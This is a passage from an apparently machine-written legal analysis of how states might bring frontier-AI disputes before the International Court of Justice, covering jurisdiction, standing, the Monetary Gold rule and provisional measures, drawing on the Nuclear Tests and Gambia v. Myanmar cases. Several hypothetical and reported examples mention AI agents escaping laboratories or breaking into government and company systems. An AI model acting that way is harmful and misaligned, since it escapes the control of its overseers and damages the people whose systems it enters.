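A claimant with a valid declaration can still fail to get its case heard on the merits. This happened to the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, when it tried to use the court against the nuclear arms race. On 24 April 2014 it filed applications against all nine states that have nuclear weapons. Six of them had made no declaration that would cover the case and did not consent to it. The law firm Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* lists them as China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead. The Marshall Islands had deposited its own declaration exactly a year before filing, so it sued on the first day that the twelve-month rule allowed.

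The claim against Britain rested on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits its parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and disarming. According to the International Court of Justice's judgment in the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the Marshall Islands alleged that Britain had failed to pursue such negotiations and was instead improving its weapons and planning to keep them indefinitely. It also alleged that Britain had prevented non-nuclear states from fulfilling their own treaty obligations. It asked the court to order Britain to comply within a year, if necessary by starting talks on a disarmament convention itself. The claims against India and Pakistan relied on customary law because neither had joined the treaty.

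The judges never considered any of this. Britain raised five preliminary objections, including that the two countries had no dispute when the case began. On 5 October 2016 the court split eight to eight on that objection, and President Ronny Abraham upheld it with his casting vote, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court upholds the first preliminary objection to jurisdiction* (2016). The judges then voted nine to seven that the case could not proceed to the merits. McNair Chambers reports that the corresponding votes in the Indian case were nine to seven and ten to six, and they were the same in the Pakistani case.

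The majority held that a dispute exists only if the defendant "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the claimant positively opposed its views. A formal protest is not necessary, but the judges look for evidence that one side had complained and the other knew of it before the case was filed. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two speeches. At a UN meeting in September 2013 it urged the nuclear powers to do more, and at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014 it accused them as a group of failing in their legal obligations. Britain did not attend the Nayarit conference, and the speech there did not specify what Britain had done wrong. The majority also refused to infer a dispute from the lawsuit itself or from votes on UN resolutions that covered many points at once.

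*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Crawford* notes that the court had never before dismissed an entire case for lack of a dispute. Crawford considered the awareness test new and found no support for it in earlier cases. The court had also traditionally overlooked defects that a claimant could fix by filing again, and the Marshall Islands could have fixed this one by sending a letter. *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Yusuf* also rejects awareness as a legal condition. *Nuclear Weapons and the Court* notes that only Yusuf distinguished the three cases. He thought India and Pakistan had no dispute with the Marshall Islands because both had consistently supported disarmament, and his vote explains why the court split nine to seven in those two cases and eight to eight in the third.

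Crawford seems right that the rule achieved very little beyond delay, but the delay was decisive for the Marshall Islands. In February 2017, less than five months after the judgment, Britain replaced its declaration with one that excludes disputes over nuclear weapons unless the other nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty take part. The new declaration also bars repeat claims, requires six months' written notice of any claim, and lets Britain add further exceptions with immediate effect. A government that gave notice of a suit over frontier AI would therefore give Britain six months to exclude AI disputes. Canada's 2023 declaration creates the same problem.

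Elsewhere the awareness test is fairly easy to meet. Before The Gambia sued Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya in November 2019, it sent a diplomatic note setting out its accusations. Myanmar did not answer, and in 2022 the judges accepted that a dispute had existed. A state bringing an AI case should send a similar note, naming the laboratory, the conduct and the legal rule it says was broken. A speech at an AI summit about the recklessness of the great powers would probably fail, as the Nayarit speech did. In an emergency there might be no time to send a note. British counsel conceded in 2016 that urgency and the severity of the conduct could sometimes be enough to create a dispute. That concession could help a claimant against Germany or Japan, but not against Britain, whose declaration now requires notice in every case.

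### Fitting an AI dispute into an existing treaty

Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, find that treaties now play a greater role than optional clause declarations in bringing cases to the ICJ. Several hundred treaties have a dispute clause, but claimants often have to present a broad disagreement as a breach of a fairly narrow treaty to use one.

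Ukraine brought a case against Russia at the ICJ in February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion. It could not get the court to rule on the invasion directly, but both countries had accepted the dispute clause of the Genocide Convention, and Russia had partly justified the invasion by accusing Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas. Ukraine argued that the accusation was false and that Russia had abused the convention by going to war on that basis. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. At that stage the judges needed to find only that they appeared to have jurisdiction.

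In February 2024 the International Court of Justice ruled on whether it could hear Ukraine's case against Russia under the Genocide Convention, and dismissed most of it. The court kept the request for a ruling that Ukraine had not committed genocide. It declined to decide whether the invasion was lawful, because a state that falsely accuses another of genocide and then uses force may well break other rules of international law, but does not break the Genocide Convention by doing so. Two days earlier, the court had ruled on an older case in which Ukraine challenged Russia's support for armed groups under a treaty on the financing of terrorism. It held that "funds" in that treaty did not include weapons, and found that Russia had violated the treaty only by failing to investigate some suspected financiers.

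A state suing over AI could expect similar treatment, with an early hearing for a broad complaint and a much narrower case afterwards. The Genocide Convention would be close to useless, since genocide requires an intention to destroy a group and the danger from frontier AI mostly comes from accident or recklessness. The United States and China also joined the convention on terms that prevent other states from suing them under it without their consent. The ICJ dismissed Yugoslavia's case against the United States on that ground in 1999.

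Some older commercial treaties look like a more promising basis for suing the United States. Nicaragua relied on one when it sued over American support for the contras, alongside the declarations discussed by the International Court of Justice (1984), and the court accepted both as grounds for hearing the case. American friendship treaties with Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands date from the 1950s and still have clauses that send disputes to the ICJ. They protect each country's citizens and companies inside the other country, and trade between the two. If an escaped agent destroyed a Japanese company's data in a data centre in Virginia, Japan could argue that the United States had failed to give that company the protection it promised. This would be a real case but a small one, because the judges would be deciding what the United States owed one investor and would consider the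 risk to everybody else only as background.

If the case concerned an attack on air traffic, a claimant could use the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which binds both the United States and China. Disputes under the convention go to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization and then, on appeal, to the ICJ. The claimant would still need to identify an aviation rule that the defendant broke by failing to supervise a laboratory properly.

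If a model helped somebody start an epidemic, a claimant might sue under the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO). Some lawyers suggested using the constitution's dispute clause against China over Covid-19. But the constitution mostly sets out what the WHO should do and imposes few duties on its members. In 2006 the ICJ rejected the Democratic Republic of the Congo's attempt to use the clause against Rwanda, because the Congo had not shown that the two states disagreed about what the constitution required. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

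### The law of the sea

UNCLOS has 172 parties, including China and the European Union. The United States is not a party (Congressional Research Service, *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention*, 2026). Parties may choose among ITLOS, the ICJ and arbitration, and arbitration is the default if a state has expressed no preference (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*). Whichever body hears the case can decide only disputes about the convention.

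Some AI-related harm would qualify. The convention defines marine pollution as putting harmful substances or energy into the sea, which covers waste heat from a floating data centre and oil from a tanker that an AI system ran aground. It also requires states to control pollution from technologies under their jurisdiction and from the introduction of new species, which might cover an engineered marine organism that a model helped design. ITLOS held in 2024 that greenhouse gases count as marine pollution too, so a coastal state could complain about the gas turbines that power a large training run. But that complaint would be about how the electricity was generated, so it would not apply to the same run on nuclear power, however dangerous the resulting model was.

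Most of the harms people fear from frontier AI have no connection with the sea. A model escaping from a laboratory on land, or helping an amateur make a pathogen, would not breach the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). A loose connection with the sea would probably not be enough either. In 2020 an UNCLOS tribunal declined to decide Ukraine's claims over the waters around Crimea to the extent that they depended on which state had sovereignty over the peninsula, because the convention does not cover that question.

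China's opt-outs may protect it less than they seem to. In the arbitration it brought against China in 2013, the Philippines avoided the exception for boundary disputes by asking about the legal status of reefs instead. The tribunal also refused to treat China's island-building as a military activity, because China had repeatedly described it as civilian. A government that presents its AI programme as commercial could face the same problem if it later called the programme military. Future rulings are hard to predict, though. *The Scope of Compulsory Jurisdiction and Exceptions Thereto* (2021) describes the decisions under UNCLOS as difficult to reconcile in many respects.

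The United States would be harder to sue even if it joined UNCLOS. The UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. has resolved the ambiguity in military activities exemption clause* quotes draft terms for American membership that take all three opt-outs and give each state the exclusive right to decide which of its activities are military.

### When the case turns on an absent state

Because the United States and China are so hard to sue, a claimant might instead sue a country that supplies or hosts their AI companies. It would then face the Monetary Gold rule, which comes from a 1954 ICJ case over gold that German forces had seized in Rome in 1943. The gold belonged to the National Bank of Albania. Britain claimed it because Albania had not paid the compensation the ICJ had ordered in the Corfu Channel case. Italy claimed it because Albania had nationalised the bank, in which Italy held most of the shares. Italy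 sued Britain, France and the United States, which controlled the gold. The court declined to rule because it could not decide Italy's claim without first deciding whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented to that.

The Monetary Gold rule applies only when the court cannot reach a judgment without a finding against the absent state. In 1992 the court let Nauru sue Australia over phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had governed the island jointly with Australia, because it could assess Australia's conduct on its own. In 1995 it declined to rule on Portugal's claim that Australia had acted unlawfully by making an oil treaty with Indonesia over the seabed off East Timor, because the claim depended on whether Indonesia's occupation of the territory was lawful and Indonesia was not a party to the case.

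Britain raised the same objection in the Marshall Islands case, because disarmament talks need the other nuclear powers. The majority did not need to rule on it, and Judge Crawford thought it belonged to the merits. A claimant in an AI case would probably face it too, particularly if it complained about the race between laboratories as a whole rather than about what one government failed to do.

Whether the Monetary Gold rule would block a case over the chip trade depends on how the claimant words it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction on some of the broadest terms of any state. If a claimant accused the Netherlands of helping another country's unlawful AI programme by allowing ASML's exports, the judges would first have to decide that the programme was unlawful, and the rule would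 probably stop them. If the complaint were that the Netherlands had never assessed the risks of its own exports, they would not need to judge another country's conduct. Nicaragua is testing this distinction in its case against Germany over arms supplied to Israel. In April 2024 the ICJ refused Nicaragua's request for urgent orders but also refused Germany's request to drop the case immediately. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, is not a UN member, so no state can sue it at the ICJ.

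Cloud services raise fewer difficulties. If an American company rents a data centre in Germany for a dangerous training run, a claimant can ask what the German government did to check it. The absence of the United States from the case should not matter, just as Britain's absence did not matter in the Nauru case. The practical problem is that the company could move the run to another country during the case.

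Google DeepMind is a harder example because it has its headquarters in London, has an American parent company, and may train a model in several countries. If Japan sued Britain over one of its models, Britain would argue that the important decisions and most of the computation were in the United States, and that the case was really about American regulation. Japan could answer by limiting its claim to research and testing in London and to what British officials failed to ask about them. The Monetary Gold rule would probably not block that narrower claim, but a judgment would bind only Britain, and the American parent could continue the same work in California.

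## Which states would be entitled to sue?

Once a claimant has found a basis for jurisdiction, it must also show standing, meaning that it is entitled to bring that particular claim. Japan may be able to take Britain to the ICJ over Google DeepMind, but Britain could still argue that Japan has no legal interest in the laboratory's conduct. In 1966 the ICJ rejected a case on this ground after nearly six years of proceedings. Today a state that has suffered no harm can often establish standing if the defendant owes the duty in question to a whole group of states or to all states.

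### Injured and uninjured states

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility distinguish between claimants that a breach has injured and those it has not. Under Article 42, a state is injured if the defendant owed the duty to it individually, as in a treaty between two countries. If the defendant owed the duty to a group of states or to all states, a claimant counts as injured only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of every other state owed the duty. The Commission's examples of the latter include disarmament treaties, in which each party gives up weapons only because the others do.

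Article 48 lets uninjured states make claims too. Any party to a treaty may make a claim when another party breaches a duty that protects a collective interest of the parties, and any state may do so when the duty is owed to the international community as a whole. Lawyers call the first kind of duty an obligation erga omnes partes and the second an obligation erga omnes, from the Latin for "towards all".

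Both injured and uninjured states can demand that the breach stop and that the defendant guarantee not to repeat it. Only an injured state can claim reparation for its own losses, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in its 2025 climate opinion. An uninjured state can seek reparation only on behalf of the injured state or the people the duty protects.

For years, states hardly ever used that last power. The Commission had conceded that the power was partly "progressive development", meaning that it went beyond settled law. Hofbauer and Janig's *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), a post on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, finds only one arguable earlier use, by the Netherlands in an arbitration over the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship that Russia had seized.

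### How the ICJ came to accept uninjured claimants

Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa at the International Court of Justice in 1960 over its rule of South West Africa, now Namibia, where it had imposed apartheid. South Africa governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate, and both claimants had been League members. In 1966 the judges split seven to seven, and the court decided, on its president's casting vote, that the two countries had no legal right or interest of their own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. It added that international law did not recognise an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest. The judgment caused outrage, particularly among newly independent states, and three months later the UN General Assembly voted to end the mandate.

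The court signalled a change in 1970, in a case unrelated to human rights. Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in Barcelona Traction, a Canadian electricity company that the Spanish courts had declared bankrupt. Belgium lost because only Canada, the company's home state, could claim for harm to the company. But the judges said in passing that some duties are by their nature "the concern of all States", and gave as examples the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. The remark did not affect the outcome, and for four decades it was unclear whether other states could rely on it.

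In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could sue Senegal for failing to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, whom Belgium suspected of torture. Some of the people who had complained to the Belgian authorities were Belgian citizens, which might have given Belgium a special interest in the case, but the court held that it didn't need one. All parties to the Convention against Torture share an interest in seeing torturers tried, so any of them may ask the court to order another party to end its breach.

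Australia sued Japan over whaling in the Antarctic without relying on an injury of its own. It claims a large part of Antarctica and the waters off it, and could have argued that Japan was killing whales in Australian waters. But when a judge asked at the hearing what injury Australia had suffered, its lawyers answered that it was suing in the common interest of all parties to the whaling convention. Japan contested jurisdiction and the merits but never challenged Australia's standing, and the 2014 judgment does not discuss it, so the case is weak authority on that point. It is still the best precedent for a suit over a regulatory treaty, and an AI agreement would probably resemble the whaling convention more than a ban on torture.

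The Gambia then tested the rule against a defendant that did object. It sued Myanmar in 2019 over the army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, with the support of the 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. In its preliminary objections, Myanmar (2021) argued that the Genocide Convention allows no *actio popularis*. It also argued that even if uninjured parties could sue, their right to do so depended on that of the country the events had specially affected. That country was Bangladesh, which had taken in hundreds of thousands of refugees. But Bangladesh had joined the convention on terms that prevented it from using the dispute clause without the other side's consent, so under Myanmar's rule, no country might have been able to bring the case.

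In its July 2022 judgment, *Application of the Genocide Convention*, the International Court of Justice rejected these objections by fifteen votes to one. It held that any party to the convention may sue another, whatever the nationality of the victims, and that the effect on Bangladesh did not reduce the other parties' rights. It also rejected the claim that the Islamic organisation was the real applicant, because The Gambia had sued in its own name over its own dispute, and outside support did not change that. A small country could therefore sue over AI with money and lawyers from a coalition.

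The International Court of Justice's 2022 ruling left open whether a state that was not itself injured could also obtain reparation for the victims. On 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the court ordered such reparation after finding that Myanmar had committed genocide. Bajpai (2026), in *Standing Is Not Representation*, gives the vote on genocide as nine to six. According to EJIL: Talk!, this was the first time the ICJ had ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. Myanmar must restore what the Rohingya lost and pay compensation where it cannot. The order covers the safe return of displaced people and restitution of their property, according to *Myanmar* (2026), a statement by the International Commission of Jurists, a lawyers' group with no link to the court.

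South Africa's pending case against Israel, filed in December 2023, relies on the same rule. Israel did not contest South Africa's standing at the first hearing, and in January 2024 the court provisionally accepted it and issued urgent orders about Gaza. South Africa also seeks reparation for Palestinian victims, so the November judgment directly helps its case.

### What the climate opinion added

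All the successful claimants so far relied on a treaty. No AI treaty exists, so the more pressing question for AI is whether any state could invoke the customary duty to prevent harm. The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion partly supports the view that any state could. The Court held that states' duties to protect the climate system and the rest of the environment from greenhouse gases are owed to all states, "in particular the obligation to prevent significant transboundary harm". It reasoned that every state has an interest in commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas.

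A claimant in an AI case would read that passage as applying to the whole duty to prevent harm. The defendant would answer that the sentence concerns greenhouse gases and the reasoning concerns commons, which do not include a hospital's computer network. The defendant's argument is stronger for ordinary cyber intrusions, which harm particular victims. For an engineered pandemic or a loss of control that no border could contain, the claimant can argue that the common interest is at least as strong as it is in the atmosphere. The court did not expressly limit its reasoning to the environment, and it referred more broadly to rules about "global common goods", with the climate system as an example.

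The opinion also matters for countries that stay out of treaties. Courtoy stresses in *Halftone Climate Justice in The Hague* that the duties of prevention and cooperation bind every state under customary law, whether or not it has joined the climate agreements. Likewise, a government could not escape a customary duty on AI by refusing to sign an AI agreement, though it could argue that no such duty exists.

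### Why standing is not enough

The International Court of Justice needs states' consent to exercise jurisdiction over them, even when the duty at issue is owed to all states. In the 1995 East Timor case, Portugal argued that Indonesia's absence should not matter because all states must respect a people's right to self-determination. The court agreed that this duty was owed to all states (erga omnes), but called its erga omnes character and the need for consent "two different things". It applied the same reasoning to genocide in 2006, when it refused to hear the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Rwanda.

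Every country might have standing to sue the United States over a reckless AI programme and still have no court in which to do so. Wide standing is useful even so, because the state with the best route to jurisdiction can bring the case. The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention's dispute clause, which Bangladesh could not use. Australia, as a Commonwealth member, could not sue Britain over an AI agent that a London laboratory had released into Australian systems. But if Britain had breached a duty owed to all states, Germany could sue and seek reparation on Australia's behalf. Britain would argue that Australia was the real claimant, but the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Myanmar.

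### Has the court opened the door too widely?

Judge Xue Hanqin of China cast the only vote against The Gambia's standing in 2022. In her view, a state's interest in seeing a treaty obeyed does not by itself entitle it to sue over every breach. She also thought the court had read too much into the Habré case, where Belgium had a real connection through its own criminal investigation. Myanmar made similar points. The Genocide Convention does not expressly give every party a right to sue, and Myanmar argued that the convention's drafting history excludes one.

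The majority reasoned that if a claimant had to show a special interest, "in many cases no State would be in a position to make a claim", because governments that commit genocide usually do it to their own people. Kress (2022), in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*, adds that a party can invoke the shared interest without showing a separate interest of its own. That view carries some weight because Myanmar appointed Kress to the case. He also noted that the case did not raise the question of whether such a state may take countermeasures, a form of retaliation that would otherwise be unlawful. Judge Xue herself later accepted South Africa's standing against Israel, recalling the damage that the 1966 judgment had done to the court.

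The majority's answer leaves some worries unresolved. Uninjured states can choose whom to sue for political reasons. They can also litigate for people who never chose them, and the question in Bajpai's title, "Who Speaks For Rohingya" in the compensation phase, has no easy answer. For AI, the biggest worry is that governments will refuse to accept dispute clauses if this would expose them to suits from well over a hundred countries. Britain rewrote its declaration after the Marshall Islands case, which suggests this fear is realistic.

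The case for wide standing is weaker for AI than for genocide in one respect, because an AI disaster would probably harm foreign states, which could then sue for themselves. But letting only injured states sue would do little to prevent a catastrophe, because there may be no specially affected state before the harm happens. That seems a good enough reason to keep standing wide and rely on consent to limit the number of cases. Several AI powers would also find it awkward to argue for narrower standing. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands intervened together in The Gambia's case against Myanmar, citing their "common interest" in the Genocide Convention's purposes, according to IIMM's *ICJ*, a case history by the UN's investigators on Myanmar.

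### Three possible claimants

If an AI agent has entered a state's government systems, as happened to Australia, that state has the simplest claim to standing. It is an injured state under Article 42 because the intrusion specially affected it, and it can seek reparation for itself. It does not need to show a large loss to have standing, though a small loss may defeat the claim on other grounds.

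If the agent broke into a company instead, the Barcelona Traction rule normally allows the state where the company is incorporated to bring the claim, but not the home state of its owners. Hugging Face has French founders but is an American company, so France could not sue the United States for the company's losses from the 2026 break-in. France would need to show harm to itself, for example to servers on its territory. A state that claims for a company must usually wait until the company has tried the defendant state's courts.

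Whether a treaty party could sue over another party's training run depends on the treaty. If an agreement with many members capped training runs to protect everyone from a shared danger, any member could sue under Article 48, as Australia did over whaling. The compute cap in MIRI's draft works like a disarmament treaty, since each member holds back on the understanding that the others will too, and one secret run could make everyone else's restraint pointless. That might let every member claim as an injured state under Article 42, even before an accident.

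Some duties in a frontier AI treaty might be owed only between pairs of members, such as a promise to answer another government's request for information, and other members would not have standing to sue over them. The same limit applies to a bilateral deal. If the United States and China agreed on a cap, only those two could enforce it unless the agreement gave other states rights, even if the rest of the world depended on it.

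A state that fears a global catastrophe but is not party to any relevant treaty has the least certain claim. It can cite the climate opinion to argue under Article 48 that the duty to prevent harm is owed to everyone, but the ICJ has yet to uphold a claim by an uninjured state on customary law alone. The Marshall Islands brought similar claims against India and Pakistan, which the court dismissed without deciding this question.

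A better argument may be that such a state is itself at risk. The duty to prevent cross-border harm protects the states in danger, and if the danger is global, the claimant is one of them. It could then complain of a breach of a duty owed to itself, much as Argentina did over the pulp mills before anyone had shown damage to the river. A sceptical judge might say that a risk everyone shares gives no state a special grievance. That objection has some force, but it would protect a government from being sued because it endangered every state instead of just one. A claimant would be wise to plead both arguments. Neither would bring it compensation before any harm occurred, so its aim would be an order to stop the programme or make it safer.

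## Can a court stop a dangerous programme before harm is done?

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop France testing nuclear weapons over the South Pacific. The court issued an urgent order in 44 days, and France ignored it. Eighteen months later the judges closed both cases because France had publicly promised to stop. This is the closest precedent for a suit against a great power over a dangerous technology programme.

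### The French nuclear tests

France tested nuclear devices in the atmosphere in six of the seven years up to 1972, mostly at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of Australia. On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each filed a case against France at the International Court of Justice. According to the court's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), Australia complained that fallout landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, and that the tests interfered with ships and aircraft and polluted the high seas. It also claimed that it and every other country had a right to be free of atmospheric testing by anyone. It asked the court to rule that further tests would be unlawful, and to urgently order France to stop testing until the case was decided.

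France replied by letter a week later that the court plainly had no jurisdiction, and it sent nobody to the hearings. Its 1966 optional clause declaration excluded disputes about "activities connected with national defence". Australia relied mainly on a different source of consent, the General Act, a 1928 treaty on settling disputes. Both countries had joined it, and France had attached no such exception to it. France answered that the treaty had lapsed when the League of Nations ended.

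The judges heard Australia's lawyers over four days in May and issued their order on 22 June, by eight votes to six. They needed to find only that Australia's grounds appeared to offer a basis for jurisdiction, and they left the final decision on jurisdiction for later. They also required little proof of harm. France had pointed to reports by Australia's own radiation advisers, all of which found that the fallout did not endanger Australians' health. The court answered that the information before it did not "exclude the possibility" that fallout might prove to have caused irreparable damage. It told both sides not to aggravate the dispute, and told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia. New Zealand got an equivalent order. The judges declined to protect Australia's wider claims about the high seas and everyone's freedom from testing, so the order rested on its claim about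 fallout reaching its own territory.

France began a new series of tests about a month later and held another in the summer of 1974. Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues (1974), in *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, count twelve tests in those two years. On 2 January 1974 France gave notice that it was leaving the General Act and withdrew its optional clause declaration. These steps could not end the cases already under way, but they blocked new ones. President Georges Pompidou said the same day that the tests would go on and were legal, according to the Press Association's *France to continue tests; N.Z. in total dispute*.

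Pompidou died that April. His successor, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, had also said he would continue testing, according to The Press' *Pacific tests to go on* (1974). But on 8 June his office announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer's series. Two days later, France told New Zealand in a note that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". Giscard left out that qualification at a press conference in July. In October his defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and agreed with a questioner that he had left out the qualification.

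Australia's attorney-general told the Senate in September that, in legal terms, the country had nothing from France. But the International Court of Justice (1974) held on 20 December, by nine votes to six, that the French statements taken together were a binding promise to the whole world, so Australia had what it wanted and there was nothing left to decide. The judges never ruled on whether they had jurisdiction or whether the tests were lawful, and the urgent order lapsed with the judgment.

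Onyeama and the three judges who wrote with him thought the majority had rewritten the claim. Australia's main request was a declaration that the tests were unlawful. That would have covered the twelve tests already held and could have supported a later demand for compensation. A promise about 1975 could do neither. The court had also told the parties to argue only about jurisdiction and admissibility, and then decided the case on a point that neither had argued. Because France had withdrawn its consent, Australia could not file again. The dissenters also said the majority had placed an obligation on France without first establishing jurisdiction over it. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro* (De Castro, 1974) makes a similar complaint.

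These are strong objections. The majority may have thought a promise that France would keep was better than a ruling it would ignore, but the judgment does not give that as a reason.

The claimants could ask the court to re-examine the situation if the judgment's "basis" were affected. In June 1995 France ended a three-year moratorium by announcing eight final underground tests, according to The Strategist's *The National Archives releases (part 3)* (2018), which draws on Australian cabinet papers. New Zealand returned to the court on 21 August. According to the International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995), it argued that its 1973 claim had covered contamination from tests of any kind. In 1974 people had believed underground tests were safe, but newer evidence suggested that the weakened atoll might split and release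 its radioactive waste. New Zealand wanted France to stop until it had assessed the environmental impact, and said the precautionary principle required France to prove in advance that the tests would not pollute the sea.

France set off the first device on 5 September 1995, six days before the hearing. New Zealand's prime minister wrote to the court's president, asking him to use his emergency powers while the judges considered the request. The president answered that he could hardly do so without prejudging the case. On 22 September the court dismissed the request by twelve votes to three. It reasoned that the 1974 judgment rested on France's promise to stop atmospheric tests, so only a return to atmospheric tests could reopen the case. The judges did not decide what precaution required or whether France had to carry out an environmental assessment. In *Dissenting opinion by Judge ad hoc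 Sir Geoffrey Palmer*, Palmer objected that New Zealand had never restricted its claim to atmospheric tests. He was New Zealand's own appointee, but he was right about what it had filed. The court itself had narrowed the claim in 1974, and it relied on that narrower version to dismiss New Zealand's request 21 years later.

### How much did the lawsuit move France?

France stopped testing in the atmosphere while the cases were pending and never resumed. The litigation may have contributed to the change. In a letter to France that is among the International Court of Justice's documents, New Zealand called the move underground "a measure of response" to its concerns, but also complained that France had not renounced atmospheric tests without qualification.

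The evidence for other causes is better. France carried on through two test seasons after the order, which is hard to explain if it feared the court. Its June 1974 announcement gave a technical reason, the stage its weapons programme had reached. Judge Isaac Forster, who voted with the majority in 1974, wrote that he saw no concession "wrested from France" by the proceedings, only a technical step that was due anyway. France also already knew how to test underground, having done so in the Sahara before it came to the Pacific.

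Protests continued alongside the lawsuit. Greenpeace boats delayed the 1972 tests by several weeks, and in 1973 New Zealand sent a frigate towards the test site, which the Navy Museum's *French Nuclear Testing at Mururoa* calls a unique act in the country's political history. The New Zealand government's account, NZHistory's *World Court condemns French nuclear tests*, attributes France's move to underground testing to continuing protest and international pressure. *Radiological Risk Imposition as Environmental Violence* (2024), a chapter on the tests' legacy, links the change to "mounting international disapproval". The lawsuit's effect can't be cleanly separated from that of the wider pressure, because protesters could quote the court's order against France.

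The litigation probably did more to make the change permanent than to cause it. Before December 1974, the French government could have gone back on what it had said at a press conference. Afterwards, doing so would have broken an obligation the court had spelled out, and the claimants could have reopened their cases. In 1976 Giscard repeated the promise to New Zealand's prime minister, according to The Press' *Promise on tests* (1976). But the promise covered only one method of testing, and France later exploded about 150 more devices beneath the atolls.

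### When a public promise binds a government

The 1974 judgment is still the main authority on promises that a state makes on its own. A government's public statement about its future conduct, oral or written, is binding under international law if the government intends to be bound. No other state has to accept it or give anything in return. France could not reconsider its promise at will. But such statements limit a state's freedom, so judges interpret them narrowly.

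France's intention to be bound was always the weak point, since none of its statements mentioned a legal commitment. Later cases made the rule harder to satisfy. In 1975 the president of Mali told a French news agency that his country would accept an African mediation commission's decision on its border with what is now Burkina Faso. In 1986 an ICJ chamber held that his statement had not bound Mali. The judges reasoned that France could commit itself to the whole world only by making a statement of its own, whereas Mali and its neighbour could have signed an agreement.

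In 2005 Rwanda's justice minister told a UN human rights meeting that Rwanda would soon withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties. The International Court of Justice accepted in 2006 that a minister can bind a state within his own field, but found this statement too vague because it gave no timetable and did not mention the treaty at issue. The same year, the International Law Commission adopted guiding principles under which only "clear and specific" statements create obligations. In 2018 the court also held that Chile's statements over decades that it was willing to discuss Bolivia's access to the sea had not obliged it to negotiate.

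If a head of government announced on television that no company in the country would train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP before 2029, a court could well hold the government to that promise. The speaker has authority to commit the state, the audience is the whole world, and the promise contains a number and a date. President Trump's remark after the Shenzhen summit about "minimum guardrails" would not be binding, because he added that the two leaders had not defined them. A company's announcement of a pause would not bind its government.

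Even the clear promise has weaknesses. If Washington announced a pause to encourage Beijing to match it, judges might treat the announcement as an opening offer and, following the Mali case, ask why the two governments had not signed an agreement. They would also read the words as literally as they did in 1995, so a promise about training runs above a threshold would still allow a smaller run, or heavy further training of an existing model, even if the result was just as dangerous. France ran its own tests, but an AI pause would mostly restrain private companies, so the government's obligation would be to prevent them from breaching it. A government could also try to withdraw the promise by arguing, as the Commission's principles allow, that circumstances had changed fundamentally, for instance because a rival had pulled ahead.

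A binding promise also does not give a court jurisdiction. In 1974 the claimants already had a case pending, and the judges left them a way to return to court. A country relying on a new promise about AI would need its own basis for jurisdiction. Treating promises as binding may even discourage useful ones, since a government with good lawyers will keep its statements vague.

### What a claimant must show today

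The ICJ's test for provisional measures is stricter than it was in 1973, and its present form dates largely from 2009. The claimant must first show that the court appears to have jurisdiction. It need not prove this conclusively, so the old argument about national defence might still not prevent an urgent order today. But if the defendant has not accepted the court's jurisdiction at all, the request will fail.

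The claimant must next show that the rights it wants to protect are plausible, which was not required in 1973. The judges look for some legal and factual basis without deciding whether the defendant has broken the law. In 2017 Ukraine obtained measures against Russia under a treaty on racial discrimination but failed under a treaty on terrorist financing, because it had not presented enough evidence of the intention or knowledge that the second treaty required. In an AI case, a party to a treaty with a compute cap would pass this step easily. A state relying on the customary duty to prevent harm would have to persuade the court that the duty plausibly covers AI, which would be easier if the harm were a pandemic or a failed power grid than if it were stolen files.

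The measures requested must also be linked to those rights. A government that complains only about a missing risk assessment will struggle to get a ban on all frontier training. It has a better chance of getting a narrower order, such as one keeping a model off the internet until someone has assessed its risks.

Last, there must be a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights before the final judgment. Money can usually make up for lost trade, but not for death or the release of something that nobody can recall. In recent orders the ICJ has treated a case as urgent when the harmful act could "occur at any moment" before its final decision. That decision often takes several years, so the test is easier for a claimant to meet than the word "imminent" suggests.

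A defendant can sometimes avoid an order by making a promise. In 2009 Belgium asked for an order keeping Hissène Habré in Senegal. Senegal assured the court that it would not let him leave, so the judges found no urgency and refused the order. In December 2013 Timor-Leste complained that Australian agents had seized documents from one of its lawyers. Australia's attorney-general promised to keep them from the rest of the government, except for national security purposes. The court presumed that Australia would keep its word, but it ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed because the exception left a risk. A state accused over AI would probably offer a similar promise. If it agreed to pause its companies' training runs but exempted military ones, the claimant should cite the Timor-Leste order.

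### How quickly the judges act

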